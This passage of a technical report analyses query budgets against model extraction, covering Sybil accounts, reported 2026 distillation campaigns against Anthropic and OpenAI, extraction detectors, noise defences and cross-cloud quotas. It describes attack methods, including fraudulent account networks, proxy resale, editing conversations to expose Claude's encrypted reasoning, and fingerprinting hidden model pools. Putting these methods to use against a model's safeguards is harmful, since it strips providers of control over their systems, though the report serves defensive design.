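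### Giving unused budget to requests that can wait

Fixed quotas leave some of the budget unused. Suppose somebody visits a news site with ads from many sellers and a blog with ads from one seller. The news site's quota runs out while most of the blog's is unused, even though the global budget has not run out.

*Big Bird* offers a batch scheduler for requests that can wait. It divides the useful life of each period's data into T intervals, perhaps a week each, and releases 1/T of the global budget at the start of each interval. Unused budget carries over. During the interval, all the quotas apply, and the scheduler queues requests it can't grant. At the end of the interval, it lifts the publisher quotas but keeps the seller quotas, then works through the queue. Requests that draw on the publisher with the least estimated use go first, and for each publisher, smaller requests go before larger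 ones.

The scheduler has to estimate use from public information, because ordering requests by private browsing data could reveal some of that data. It also gives up some protection to use more of the budget. With the same settings, an attacker can take at most 2 × (U − 1), so each action after the first could take 2 instead of 1.6. The researchers consider this bound pessimistic, because the attacker would also have to get ahead of honest requests in an ordering that favours small ones.

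### Tests on advertising data

Criteo's dataset covers 30 days of advertising, with 104 million ads on 220,000 publisher sites and about 10,000 campaigns. The researchers treated the campaigns as sellers and resampled the data to resemble the real distribution of activity across devices. The resampled data had 4.6 million ads and 5.6 million purchases or other responses on 1.4 million devices. They used the first ten days to set the limits and the other 20 to test them.

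The honest requests came from the 73 sellers with at least 100 responses a day. Each seller chose its ε to get an expected error of about 5%. A publisher quota of 1 was too low because it blocked nearly a third of the reports. Quotas of 2 or more added no error.

The researchers then simulated an attacker with ten popular publishers and ten popular sellers. After every user action, the attacker redirected the browser to seven more domains. The test was severe because they allowed eight new domains per action instead of the two or three they recommend.

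With a global budget but no quotas, the attacker could drain the budget, and the largest errors in honest sellers' results rose sharply. With the 95% settings, the errors were as low as they would have been with no global budget. A publisher quota of about 7 or more let the attacker do damage again. The batch scheduler kept errors low during the attack at every quota the researchers tried, and without an attack it did so even at a publisher quota of 0.5.

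The researchers describe their attack tests as preliminary, and the tests have limits that matter for other uses. Criteo was the only advertising firm in the data, so the researchers couldn't test an attack that uses many firms. Because Criteo changed its device identifiers every day, a budget period could last only one day. Real periods would be longer and involve more firms, and the researchers expect them to need larger budgets or stricter limits.

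*Big Bird* also assumes that browsers can tell clicks from automatic redirects, and that attackers can't easily persuade many people to visit many of their domains. If either assumption fails, the global budget still protects privacy, but attackers can drain it more easily. The separate guarantee for each site is weaker than it looks, because its proof assumes that activity on one site doesn't depend on results that another site has received. *Big Bird* still recommends site budgets, but relies on the global budget when companies cooperate.

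### Why a query budget offers less certainty

In differential privacy, the total loss is a proved upper bound that holds regardless of the attacker's method or outside knowledge. A model owner can count answers just as exactly, but a limit of 900,000 is safe only if the estimate of Q* is right. If somebody finds a way to make a good copy from 600,000 answers, the budget was already too large, and the owner could not tell this from the count.

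New research also tends to make a privacy budget go further but shrink a query budget. Luo and colleagues replaced simple addition with Rényi differential privacy, which calculates the combined privacy loss more tightly. The training programs leaked less than the simple sum suggested, so the same budget could support many more of them or much larger ones. A better extraction attack lowers Q*, which leaves the owner with fewer queries to divide.

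PrivateKube gives each new block of data a full privacy budget, because nobody has learned anything from it yet. A model's owner has no such reason to refill a query budget, because the model an attacker is copying stays the same.

Adding noise also doesn't transfer well from privacy systems to AI models. Criteo's sellers want totals over hundreds or thousands of purchases, so they can tolerate random errors in each result, but a hospital wants the right answer about one patient.

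*Big Bird* applies a separate budget to each person's browser. Draining one browser's budget has little effect on a seller's totals, so to have a larger effect, an attacker has to get many people to visit several times each. A model with one shared budget lacks this protection.

### Design ideas that still apply

Several of these methods work for a query budget because they require only that spent queries don't return. The owner of the diagnostic model could release the common reserve gradually, as PrivateKube does. Suppose 1,000 of the 180,000 reserve queries become available each day and unused ones accumulate. A thief with a stolen key could then take only 1,000 on the first day. If nobody has used the reserve by day 20, a hospital with a sudden need could draw up to 20,000 at once. But a hospital with a large need in the first week would have to wait.

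The owner could also combine gradual release with a queue. Urgent scans would go through immediately, while a hospital that wanted to recheck old scans could put them in a weekly batch. At the end of the week, the service would use the released reserve queries to process the batch, starting with the hospital that had received the fewest so far. This would not affect the guaranteed shares. Some research projects need a complete set of results, so it makes sense to adopt PrivateKube's rule and approve such a project in full or not at all.

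*Big Bird* avoids deducting from a budget twice for the same information. In its shoe example, five reports about one purchase would use 1.5 of the global budget if the browser deducted 0.3 for each. It deducts only 0.9, because some of the reports cover separate parts of the same record and together reveal no more than one complete report. A model's owner could store each answer and return it without deducting from the budget again when the same hospital resends the same scan. The service must return the stored answer exactly, without fresh noise. Reusing answers would stop a faulty archiving script from draining the budget by submitting one scan all night. It wouldn't stop an attacker, who can change a single pixel to make every scan new.

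The most valuable lesson from *Big Bird* may be to limit how quickly new quotas appear. User clicks impose that limit on websites, and a model's owner needs something equally hard to produce in bulk. For hospitals, that could be a signed contract or a scan number from a medical records system. Suppose the owner sets aside the reserve of 180,000 queries for new hospitals and admits one every 36 days, with 36,000 queries each. Five can join over the model's 180 days in service, which uses the whole reserve. An applicant who submits 100 applications on the first day gets at most one share, because only one place is open.

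But the other 99 applications would still be ahead of any honest hospital that applied later. The attacker could no longer use up the queries, but could fill the waiting list instead. Admitting customers slowly therefore helps only if the owner can recognise that one applicant is behind all 100 applications, or can make applying burdensome enough that nobody submits so many.

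## Decide who counts as one tenant

The easier it is to open another account, the less a limit on each account restrains an attacker. The owner of the hospital model can check an applicant against a signed contract, but many public services open an account for anyone with an email address and a bank card. Their designers have to decide which accounts share a budget and how much evidence they need to treat two accounts as one.

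### The price of another account

If each account can draw b queries over the model's life, an attacker needs

n = Q* / b

accounts, rounded up. In Example B, the public service, 12 accounts are enough if each can draw the normal 90,000 queries. To force the attacker to open 1,000 accounts, the owner would have to cut the budget to about 1,000 queries. That is under six a day for tenants who normally send 500.

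The attacker pays for accounts and for queries, so the total cost is

a × n + c × Q*,

where a is the price of one working account and c the price of one query. A tighter budget raises only the first part. The table assumes a price of one cent per query, which makes a million queries cost $10,000.

| Budget per account | Accounts needed | Total cost at $5 an account | Total cost at $500 an account |
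|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 12 | $10,060 | $16,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | $10,500 | $60,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $15,000 | $510,000 |

When accounts are cheap, cutting every tenant's budget by 99% raises the attacker's bill by only 50%. Making accounts expensive works better, especially when combined with a moderate budget, but honest customers bear that cost too. A $500 identity check for all 2,000 tenants would cost them or the provider $1 million.

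Closing attack accounts early has the same effect on the attacker as a lower budget, without reducing anyone else's budget. If the provider closes each attack account after an average of 2,000 answers, the attacker needs 500 accounts instead of 12. But the attacker keeps the answers from every closed account, so the provider has to find the accounts faster than the attacker can replace them.

The formula can also overstate the cost. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes proxy services that resell access to models through thousands of accounts opened with false identities and stolen payment cards, or through keys stolen from legitimate companies. Somebody else then pays for the queries, so c falls towards zero.

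### Why the provider needs outside evidence

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) argues that without a central authority to vouch for participants, a system can't keep out false identities, or Sybils, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and the timing of tests.

Suppose a service admits anyone whose computer solves a puzzle that takes an ordinary machine an hour. Someone with 50 machines can pass as 50 customers. If applicants can solve the puzzle whenever they like, even one machine can get 24 identities a day. To prevent this, the service would have to make everyone solve the puzzle at the same time and know that nobody has much more computing power than anybody else.

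Douceur was writing about networks with no central authority, whereas a model provider controls who gets an account. It can refuse to open one until a bank, a company register or a hospital regulator has confirmed who the applicant is. The provider's confidence in the applicant's identity then depends on how reliable those records are. An email address proves very little because one person can have hundreds.

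### Accounts in the 2026 campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers): over 150,000 for DeepSeek, over 3.4 million for Moonshot and over 13 million for MiniMax.

Dividing 16 million exchanges by 24,000 accounts gives about 670 per account. A budget of 90,000 would not have affected an account near that average. Lowering the budget to 670 would have, but it would also leave honest tenants in Example B with fewer than four queries a day. The proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic found is more worrying, because it could collect a million answers by taking 50 from each account.

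Use per account varied widely around this average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, according to Anthropic. Even if that meant 999, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, five times the overall figure. A budget of 2,000 might have slowed that campaign while barely affecting the others. Anthropic did not publish the number of accounts for DeepSeek or MiniMax, or say how use varied within a campaign. The average may also include accounts that Anthropic closed soon after they opened, which would make it understate how much attackers needed from each account.

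Later disclosures give separate figures for several campaigns. The table compares three more campaigns from Anthropic's September report with the Moonshot and OpenAI cases described earlier. The last column is calculated.

| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | At most about 860 |
| Zhipu, 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
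| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 2 days | 16,000 | More than 4,000 | About 2 |

The Zhipu rate assumes that all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts. Only Alibaba, on its busiest day, exceeded the 500 queries a day that a normal tenant sends in Example B. The rates differ by a factor of several hundred, so an owner who sets a budget to catch one campaign could easily miss another.

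Volume was a poor guide in OpenAI's case too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July. The requests in the table came during a surge on 24 and 25 July. When OpenAI looked for related patterns in prompts, it found a cluster of more than 15,000 users, nearly four times as many as took part in the surge.

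All these figures are the companies' own findings. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treats the February claims as allegations and reports that sceptical commentators pointed to disputes over how Anthropic had collected its own training data. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the campaign it reported to people associated with Moonshot, but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

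American security agencies later named six Chinese companies, including the three Anthropic accused in February. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies say the six obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests. This supports the general picture, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data.

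To the designer of a budget, whether the provider was right to link the accounts in a campaign matters more than which company was behind it. If some of the accounts belonged to unrelated customers, the provider has overestimated how much any one attacker collected and has probably closed the accounts of people who did nothing wrong.

### Choosing the unit

The provider can attach a budget to anything from a single key to a large group of accounts. Each choice stops a different kind of abuse, but with any of them, separate customers can end up sharing one budget.

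| Unit | What a budget on it stops | Whom it can wrongly merge | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | One faulty script or one stolen key | Everyone who uses an app that runs on a single key | Almost none |
| User | One employee using up a company's allowance | Colleagues who share a login | An email address or phone number |
| Organisation | A customer creating more keys or users | University departments and a reseller's customers | Billing details the provider usually has already |
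| Payment method | Many accounts that use one card | Departments that share a purchasing card, and customers who pay through a reseller | Comparison of payment details across accounts |
| Verified legal entity | Invented companies | Hospitals or laboratories with one legal owner | Registration papers and sometimes identity documents |
| Cluster of linked accounts | Coordinated accounts that leave common traces | Strangers on a shared network, such as a campus | Records of network addresses, devices, timing and prompts |

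Keys and users make poor units for a lifetime budget because a customer can create more of them at almost no cost. They are still useful for setting smaller limits within that budget. Payment cards are harder to multiply, unless an attacker buys stolen ones.

Checking legal entities raises the cost of an account considerably, and it suits the 20 hospitals because they already sign contracts. But it doesn't reveal who owns a company. Anthropic says MiniMax ran a service reselling access to American models through a shell company with no obvious connection to its parent. A provider that checked only the shell company's registration would have found a real company. To count it and MiniMax as one tenant, the provider would also need to know who controlled it.

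Merging customers is harmless if the provider adjusts the budget to match. Suppose a university in Example B has 30 research groups that each send the normal 500 queries a day. If the university counts as one tenant, its budget of 90,000 queries runs out in six days. The provider could give it 30 shares, but one organisation would then have 2.7 million queries, almost three times Q*.

Attackers can look for such exceptions. Anthropic said in February that fraudulent accounts most often came through its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, and that it had strengthened verification for all three. A provider should therefore ask for better evidence before it grants a larger budget. It could ask the university to name a person responsible for each research group, and give each group its own budget.

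Resellers are harder, because the provider sees one customer where there may be hundreds. In one of Anthropic's cases, an account that seemed to belong to a single user was relaying messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. A provider can ask a legitimate reseller to label each customer's queries with a stable code, which need not reveal the customer's name, and then give each code a budget. But a dishonest reseller can invent customers, so the provider also has to cap the reseller's total.

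A cluster is the only unit that directly addresses a coalition, but it requires the most surveillance. The provider has to keep traces of how people use the service and compare them across accounts. It can reduce the intrusion by deleting the traces after a fixed period and by storing card numbers in a scrambled form that shows only whether two match. It can also ask for identity documents only when it has a reason to. According to Anthropic, its systems can require a user to verify their identity after signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

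Some coalitions contain no linked accounts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors. Applications and routing services had recorded their users' conversations with Claude and sold them. Those users may have been genuine, unrelated customers who didn't know that one buyer was getting their conversations. Even a perfect identity check would have given each of them a separate budget. Only a cap on the service's total output limits what such a buyer can collect, and Example B has no room for one.

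### Stricter rules for new accounts

Anthropic's rules for handling Claude's reasoning, for example, depend on account age and links between accounts. When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns an encrypted record called a thinking block. The customer's software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that attackers had edited the earlier conversation to make Claude reveal the block's contents.

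The API now checks whether the earlier conversation is unchanged. On four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the check applies only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. On two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it applies to every account. Anthropic started with new accounts because that is where it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse. Established customers therefore didn't have to change their software immediately, but older accounts became more valuable to attackers.

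Under a second rule, which covers four models, Claude can read a thinking block only for the account that created it or a linked account. Anthropic automatically links accounts in the same parent organisation on its own platform, and does the same for organisations on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The rule makes it harder for an attacker to move saved transcripts to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

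Honest customers benefit from declaring these links because linked accounts can continue each other's work. But a query budget discourages this, since linked accounts would share one allowance and might get less in total. A provider could reduce the problem by giving linked accounts something in return, such as access to a common reserve.

A mistake under Anthropic's rule also does fairly little harm. If two accounts belong to the same customer but aren't linked, the API drops the thinking block and still answers, perhaps more slowly and with more tokens. Under a query budget, mistakenly linking two accounts could leave a customer with no answers.

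Neither rule limits how many ordinary answers an account receives, but the owner of Example B could apply the same idea to budgets. Suppose new accounts can send 50 queries a day for their first 30 days and 500 a day afterwards. If the provider finds and closes attack accounts within those 30 days, each yields at most 1,500 answers instead of 15,000. The attacker then needs 667 accounts to collect one million answers, compared with 67 without the rule.

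The rule does little against a patient attacker whose accounts remain undetected. Each account would still yield 76,500 answers over 180 days, so the attacker would need 14 accounts instead of 12. Honest new users would get a tenth of the normal budget for a month, unless the provider lifted the restriction for those who verified their identity.

### Finding accounts that work together

Providers look for links between accounts in their behavior as well as in what customers declare. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. It also compared IP addresses and request metadata. Moonshot's accounts were harder to link because they were of several types and used different access routes.

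Researchers have concentrated on the queries themselves. SEAT, a detector by Zhang and colleagues, uses an encoder, a model that turns each query into a list of numbers so that similar queries have similar lists. SEAT relies on extraction queries resembling one another in ways that ordinary queries don't, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025). Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder on deliberately difficult examples to make it harder to fool. For comparison, *FDINet* (2023) used a version of SEAT whose encoder was the protected model after further training, with an alarm threshold that rarely flagged ordinary queries.

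Zhang and colleagues tested SEAT on one account at a time. Used that way, it is vulnerable to an attacker who spreads similar queries over many accounts. Liu and colleagues adapted SEAT to their own detector's batches of 1,500 queries, which can come from several accounts. When a tenth of the queries were attacks, the adapted SEAT flagged 64.5% of batches and their detector flagged 93.7%. SEAT also raised false alarms on 13.6% of ordinary batches, compared with 0.3% for their detector. The comparison may be unfair to SEAT, because Zhang and colleagues designed it for a different task and Liu and colleagues replaced its encoder with a general one.

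Example B's million queries a day would fill 667 batches. On a day without any attack, at the measured rates, SEAT would raise false alarms on about 91 of them and the newer detector on two. Neither detector would identify which accounts in a batch triggered the alarm.

Twelve attackers sending normal volumes would also be hard to find in the whole service's traffic, because they would account for only 0.6% of queries. The newer detector missed two batches in five even when the share was 5%. The provider could make the detector much more useful by first narrowing the search with evidence from outside the queries, such as payment details and timing. If this picked out 100 possibly related accounts that included all 12 attackers, the attackers' share of that group's queries would be 12%, which is in the range where the detector worked well.

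There is also a theoretical limit on what the queries can reveal. Ari Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) studies defences that watch a client's queries for signs that the client is extracting the model. For a broad class of decision trees, Karchmer shows that no efficient defence of this kind can both let honest clients use the model and be guaranteed to stop extraction. The proof relies on a common cryptographic assumption, that computers can't efficiently recover a certain kind of hidden rule from examples containing random errors.

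If the assumption holds, an attacker can choose queries that no efficient test can tell from honest ones and still reconstruct the model from the answers. This rules out a guarantee that an efficient detector will catch every attack, but detectors may still catch the attacks people actually use. The theorem covers decision trees, not language models, and applies only to defences that rely on the queries themselves. A provider can still count answers, check identities and compare payment records.

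### When a link may be wrong

Linking accounts brings back the drain attack on a smaller scale. Suppose the provider gives every cluster 90,000 queries and wrongly places an honest tenant in one with 11 attack accounts. If each of the 12 accounts sends 500 queries a day, the budget runs out in 15 days and the honest tenant loses service for the remaining 165 days of the budget period. A malicious competitor might try to make its accounts look related to the tenant's.

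The provider should therefore restrict a tenant less for a suspected link than for a proven one. It can begin by withholding privileges outside the guaranteed share, such as access to the common reserve or permission to open more accounts. It can then ask the tenant to prove its identity, and merge the budgets only if the tenant fails or the other evidence is strong. In the meantime, the attackers can keep collecting answers from their own shares. With 12 accounts they would collect 6,000 a day, or 42,000 during a week's investigation, which is about 4% of Q*.

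The provider also needs an appeals process. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. If a provider acted against 10,000 accounts a week and were wrong about 1% of them, 100 honest customers would lose access every week.

### Making pooled answers harder to combine

A provider that can't find every coalition can try to make the answers its members receive less useful when combined. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) describes such a defence for services that sell access to image encoders. A customer sends an image and receives a list of numbers called a representation, then trains a small model on many of these lists, for example to recognise house numbers.

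The defence assumes that honest customers need representations for one task, while a copier needs them for many kinds of image. It sorts all possible representations into 4,096 buckets, so that similar ones usually fall into the same bucket, and tracks the fraction E that each user has filled. It then adds random noise to the user's representations, with a standard deviation of

σ = λ × (e^(ln(α/λ) × E/β) − 1).

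The researchers set α to 1, β to 0.8 and λ to one millionth. A user who has filled 30% of the buckets gets noise of about 0.0002, which has almost no effect. At 80% the noise reaches 1, twice the level at which accuracy on the researchers' test tasks fell to that of random guessing. The ordinary tasks filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, while varied images from a large public collection filled about 80% after 100,000 queries.

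An attacker could avoid the noise by using several accounts and sending a narrow range of images through each. The defence therefore changes the representations differently for each user, for instance by rearranging the numbers in each one. A customer with one account can train on the changed representations almost as well as on the originals. An attacker who wants to combine the results from two accounts first has to send some of the same images through both and learn from the paired results how to convert one account's representations into the other's.

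The next table shows the accuracy of small models trained on the genuine encoder or on stolen copies. CIFAR10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains house numbers. Each copier sent about 100,000 queries in total.

| User | Defence | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | No | 90.4% | 75.5% |
| Honest customer | Yes | 90.2% | 75.0% |
| Copier with 1 account | No | 68.1% | 61.5% |
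| Copier with 1 account | Yes | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| Copier with 2 accounts | Yes | 39.6% | 23.4% |
| Copier with 4 accounts | Yes | 34.0% | 21.2% |
| Copier with 6 accounts | Yes | 26.6% | 24.3% |

Honest customers lost less than one percentage point. A second account more than tripled the copier's result on CIFAR10, but the copy was still much worse than one made without the defence. Adding more accounts generally made the CIFAR10 copy worse, although on SVHN the best result, 29.6%, came from five accounts. The defence was weaker on the simpler task of recognising items of clothing, where copies still reached about 70%.

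Dubiński and colleagues say that with ten accounts, converting between them leaves no usable data. This seems to depend on the fixed number of queries. In the two-account test, the copier sent the same 10,000 images through both accounts. If each of ten accounts sends 10,000 queries and has to repeat the same images, nine of them contribute nothing new. An attacker who could send 50,000 from each would have plenty left for new images, so the defence needs a budget on each account to make conversion use up a large share of its queries.

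The method works because customers feed the representations into their own software and don't care about the order of the numbers. It would not work for a hospital that needs diagnoses a doctor can read, because two accounts that receive the same diagnosis can pool it directly. Rewording a language model's answers for each account would not help much either, since *DistillGuard* found that paraphrasing barely reduced what a student model learned.

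Customers with broad needs could also fill enough buckets to degrade their own results. If 30 laboratories share a university's account, for example, their combined images could degrade results for all of them. Someone with a stolen key could do the same deliberately by sending about 100,000 varied images. The service would still answer the key's owner, but the answers would be too noisy to use.

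## Set budgets across models and access routes

If a provider gives each model its own query budget, an attacker can get a second budget without a second account. Suppose the owner of the diagnostic model in Example A sells five variants of it: the original, a smaller and faster one, two updates and one fine-tuned for children's scans. Q* is one million, so the owner allows 200,000 queries on each variant. A coalition that uses up all five budgets gets one million answers. If those answers all teach the same skill, the coalition has reached Q* without exceeding the limit on any variant.

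An attacker can use answers from one model to help copy another, even if the two have different names. A fine-tuned variant usually behaves much like the original, and a small model trained on a large one's answers imitates them. An attacker can even use answers from models with unrelated weights to train a copy to read the same scans. The owner should therefore attach the budget to a protected asset, meaning the weights or the skill that it doesn't want anyone to copy, rather than to a model name.

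Training a few copies can show whether two variants belong to the same asset. The owner trains one copy on 10,000 answers from the original, a second on only 5,000, and a third on 5,000 from the original plus 5,000 from the variant. If the third copy is about as good as the first, the variant's answers are a full substitute and both models need one budget. If it is no better than the second, separate budgets are reasonable. For results in between, the owner can count

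w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w₅n₅,

where n is the number of answers from each variant and w is what one of them is worth compared with an answer from the original. With a weight of 0.5 for the other four variants, the coalition's million answers would count as 600,000. An attacker may find a better way to combine answers than the owner did, so an untested variant should have a weight of 1.

### One budget with smaller limits under it

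Each asset then has one extraction budget, and each variant has its own service limits. A scan sent to the children's variant must fit within both the hospital's share of the asset's budget and the variant's limit per minute. Only the service limit refills. Some variants contain a second asset, such as the ability to recognise a rare tumour, learned from data that only the owner has. The service should answer a query to such a variant only if both assets' budgets have room, and should deduct the query from both.

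Combining the budgets recreates the drain problem, because queries to one model leave fewer for the others. Each hospital's guaranteed 36,000 queries now have to cover all five variants. If a research team sends 1,500 archived scans a day to the small variant, it uses up the hospital's share in 24 days, and the emergency department, which uses only the original, has to rely on the common reserve. Without guaranteed shares, heavy use of one variant could close the other four to every hospital.

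A hospital can prevent this by dividing its own share. It might set aside 24,000 queries for the original and 4,000 for the children's variant, and leave 8,000 for any of the five. These amounts protect the emergency department because they add up to no more than 36,000. The owner can let the hospital change them at any time, since moving queries between variants doesn't raise the total. However, a stolen key alone shouldn't be enough to make the change.

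### Hiding which model answers

Some services choose the model for the customer, who states only a minimum accuracy and a maximum waiting time. An attacker then can't tell which model answered. *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (Sanyal, Hung and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this protects each model, using 12 image classifiers. The server picked at random among the models that met both requirements, and the attacker had 4,000 queries.

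The attacker first set only a time limit, so its answers came from a mixture of models. It then tried a fingerprinting attack, which starts by finding out what models the server has. The attacker asks for 50% accuracy with no tight time limit, then for 75% if the server answers or 25% if the server returns an error. It keeps halving the range until it knows the accuracy of the best model, finds that model's speed in the same way, and moves on to the next model. Fingerprinting all 12 models took 411 queries. The attacker used the other 3,589 for requests that only its target could satisfy.

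| Target | Copy's accuracy, target attacked directly | Mixed answers | After fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 67.3% | 60.1% | 66.3% |
| Medium model | 89.0% | 73.0% | 87.5% |
| Large model | 92.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% |

Fingerprinting recovered nearly all of what the attacker had lost by not knowing which model answered, but the attack using mixed answers matters more for setting a budget. When the attacker wanted to copy the large model, a random choice among 12 models would have given it only about 333 answers from that model. The copy still agreed with the large model on 80% of test images, compared with 87% in the direct attack, so answers from the other models were evidently a fair substitute. If each model had its own budget of 4,000 queries, an attacker could collect 48,000 answers about the same task. We can't tell from this experiment how well variants of a language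 model would substitute for one another, because all 12 classifiers learned from the same small set of photographs and the attack also trained on unlabelled images.

As a defence, the server added random noise to the accuracy and waiting time in each request before it chose a model. With the most noise tested, the accuracy of the medium model's copy fell from 87.5% to 77.7%, but some honest customers got a model that didn't meet their requirements, or no answer. Sanyal and colleagues recommend a setting meant to satisfy at least 80% of requests, which lowered the copy's accuracy only to 85.1%. Copies of the large model hardly changed at any setting. An owner who accepts that up to a fifth of requests may go wrong gets little protection, so hiding the models can't replace a shared budget.

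Fingerprinting also creates an exception to the rule that refused queries shouldn't count. A fingerprinting attacker learns from an error that no model is both accurate and fast enough, so the owner should count such errors against the caller's own share.

### What providers' quotas cover

Large providers' published quotas show how ready-made limits treat variants. Anthropic sets limits for each organisation, and OpenAI sets them for both organisations and the projects within an organisation's account. Google applies its Gemini API limits to each project rather than each key, while Google Cloud, which sells the same family of models to businesses, measures throughput for the whole organisation. Microsoft assigns Azure quotas to a subscription, and one company can have several subscriptions. Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells models from several developers, sets limits for each account,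 according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*. The table reflects rules published between 2025 and November 2026.

| Service | Limit applies to | Models that share a limit | How customers can divide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Organisation and project | Some families | By project |
| Anthropic | Organisation | Opus 4.5 to 4.8, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Fable 5 and 5.1 | By workspace |
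| Gemini API | Project | Limits vary by model | By using separate projects |
| Google Cloud | Organisation | None within a family | Not stated |
| Microsoft Azure | Subscription and region | Versions of one model | By deployment |
| Amazon Bedrock | Account and region | None in the main quotas | Not stated |

Google Cloud's rules are the closest example of the five-variant problem. A customer in its highest standard tier gets 10 million tokens a minute for Gemini 2.5 Flash and another 10 million for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Customers can exceed these amounts when capacity is available.

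On Azure, the allowance also grows with the number of regions and subscriptions. In Microsoft's example, each subscription gets 5,000 GPT-4.1 requests a minute in each region where the model is available. Two subscriptions across three regions therefore allow 30,000 requests a minute, enough to collect one million answers in 34 minutes. Bedrock has two endpoints (addresses to which software can send queries), and AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock* states that each has its own quotas for the same model. Bedrock's daily token quota adds no restriction by default, because it equals the per-minute quota multiplied by the number of minutes in a day.

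Anthropic's combined limits are closer to a budget for each asset, but Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have separate limits. A reviewer should also check that models with equal limits really share one. OpenAI lists Astra, Sol and Terra together at 5,000 requests a minute in its lowest paid tier, but the three may not share that limit. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*, for its separate European cloud, lists the closest thing to a cap across all models, a token limit for each account that covers all supported models in a region. But that limit resets every day, and a customer can use it up on models unrelated to the protected one.

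Azure offers the better pattern for dividing an allowance within a company. Microsoft explains that a customer with 240,000 tokens a minute can create two deployments, or running copies of a model, with 120,000 each. Neither deployment can use up the other's share. Anthropic, by contrast, allows workspace limits to add up to more than the organisation's limit. OpenAI's customers can set limits for individual models within a project, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Multiple Apps with Separate API Keys Under One OpenAI Account*. Azure's division isn't a firm guarantee, because Microsoft can lower a deployment's limit for a few hours when demand strains the capacity that customers share.

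None of these providers says that its quotas are meant to prevent extraction. They mainly describe quotas as ways to manage capacity and spending, share access fairly and prevent misuse, and OpenAI's example of misuse is someone flooding the service with requests. Anthropic cites fraud and abuse as a reason for giving new organisations lower starting limits. It says that its rules on thinking blocks, the encrypted records of Claude's reasoning, are meant to guard against distillation, but it doesn't say this about its rate limits. The size of the limits is also consistent with a purpose other than preventing extraction. In Anthropic's highest standard tier, an organisation can receive two million output tokens a minute from Opus 5.5, enough for one million 500-token answers in just over four hours.

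### Several clouds and resellers

Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry service. Amazon's cloud also offers a fifth route, Claude Platform on AWS, whose limits are managed by Anthropic, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*. A customer can therefore buy Claude through Amazon under two sets of limits. Suppose Example B's service had five such routes and allowed each tenant its normal 90,000 queries on each. A company that signed up for all five could collect 450,000 answers under its real name. Three such companies could pass Q* by pooling their answers, whereas it would take 12 tenants if each had only one budget.

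Each cloud provider can see only the traffic that passes through its own cloud. Microsoft already adds up the tokens a customer uses on each model across all subscriptions and regions. It uses the total to decide when responses may slow down, but it could also use it to enforce a budget. The model's developer is the natural party to add up the totals from different clouds, but it can do so only if the providers report them.

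Anthropic's check for edited conversations covers Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry as well as its own platform, which shows that a developer can apply one rule on several clouds. Anthropic also links accounts automatically, but it doesn't describe linking a company's Amazon organisation to its Google Cloud organisation. It also doesn't say whether the clouds send it customers' identities or query counts.

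A developer can limit total queries without that information. Suppose three clouds sell the hospital model under a combined ceiling of 900,000 queries. The developer keeps a central count and gives each cloud 5,000 queries at a time. When a cloud uses up its block, it requests another. This keeps the clouds within the ceiling without requiring them to contact the developer for every query. Near the ceiling, one cloud may run out while the other two still hold up to 10,000 unused queries between them.

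Blocks limit the total but don't stop a hospital from claiming its guaranteed share twice. With 20 known customers, the contract can prevent this by splitting each hospital's share between clouds, for example 30,000 queries on one and 6,000 on another. Example B's owner has no workable total to divide into blocks, so it would need the clouds to identify each customer the same way. They could turn each company's registration number into the same scrambled code, which would let the developer add up the company's use without learning its name. Proxy networks that use false identities would still evade this check.

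Resellers add routes in the same way, since one customer can buy directly and through two resellers under three different codes. The developer can treat each reseller as it treats a cloud and give it a fixed part of the total. The reseller then has to divide that part among its own customers, or one of them can shut out the rest. OpenAI gives developers similar advice, but its aim is to prevent high-volume misuse. It suggests that they set a daily, weekly or monthly usage limit for each of their users and consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

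### When a new version should reset the count

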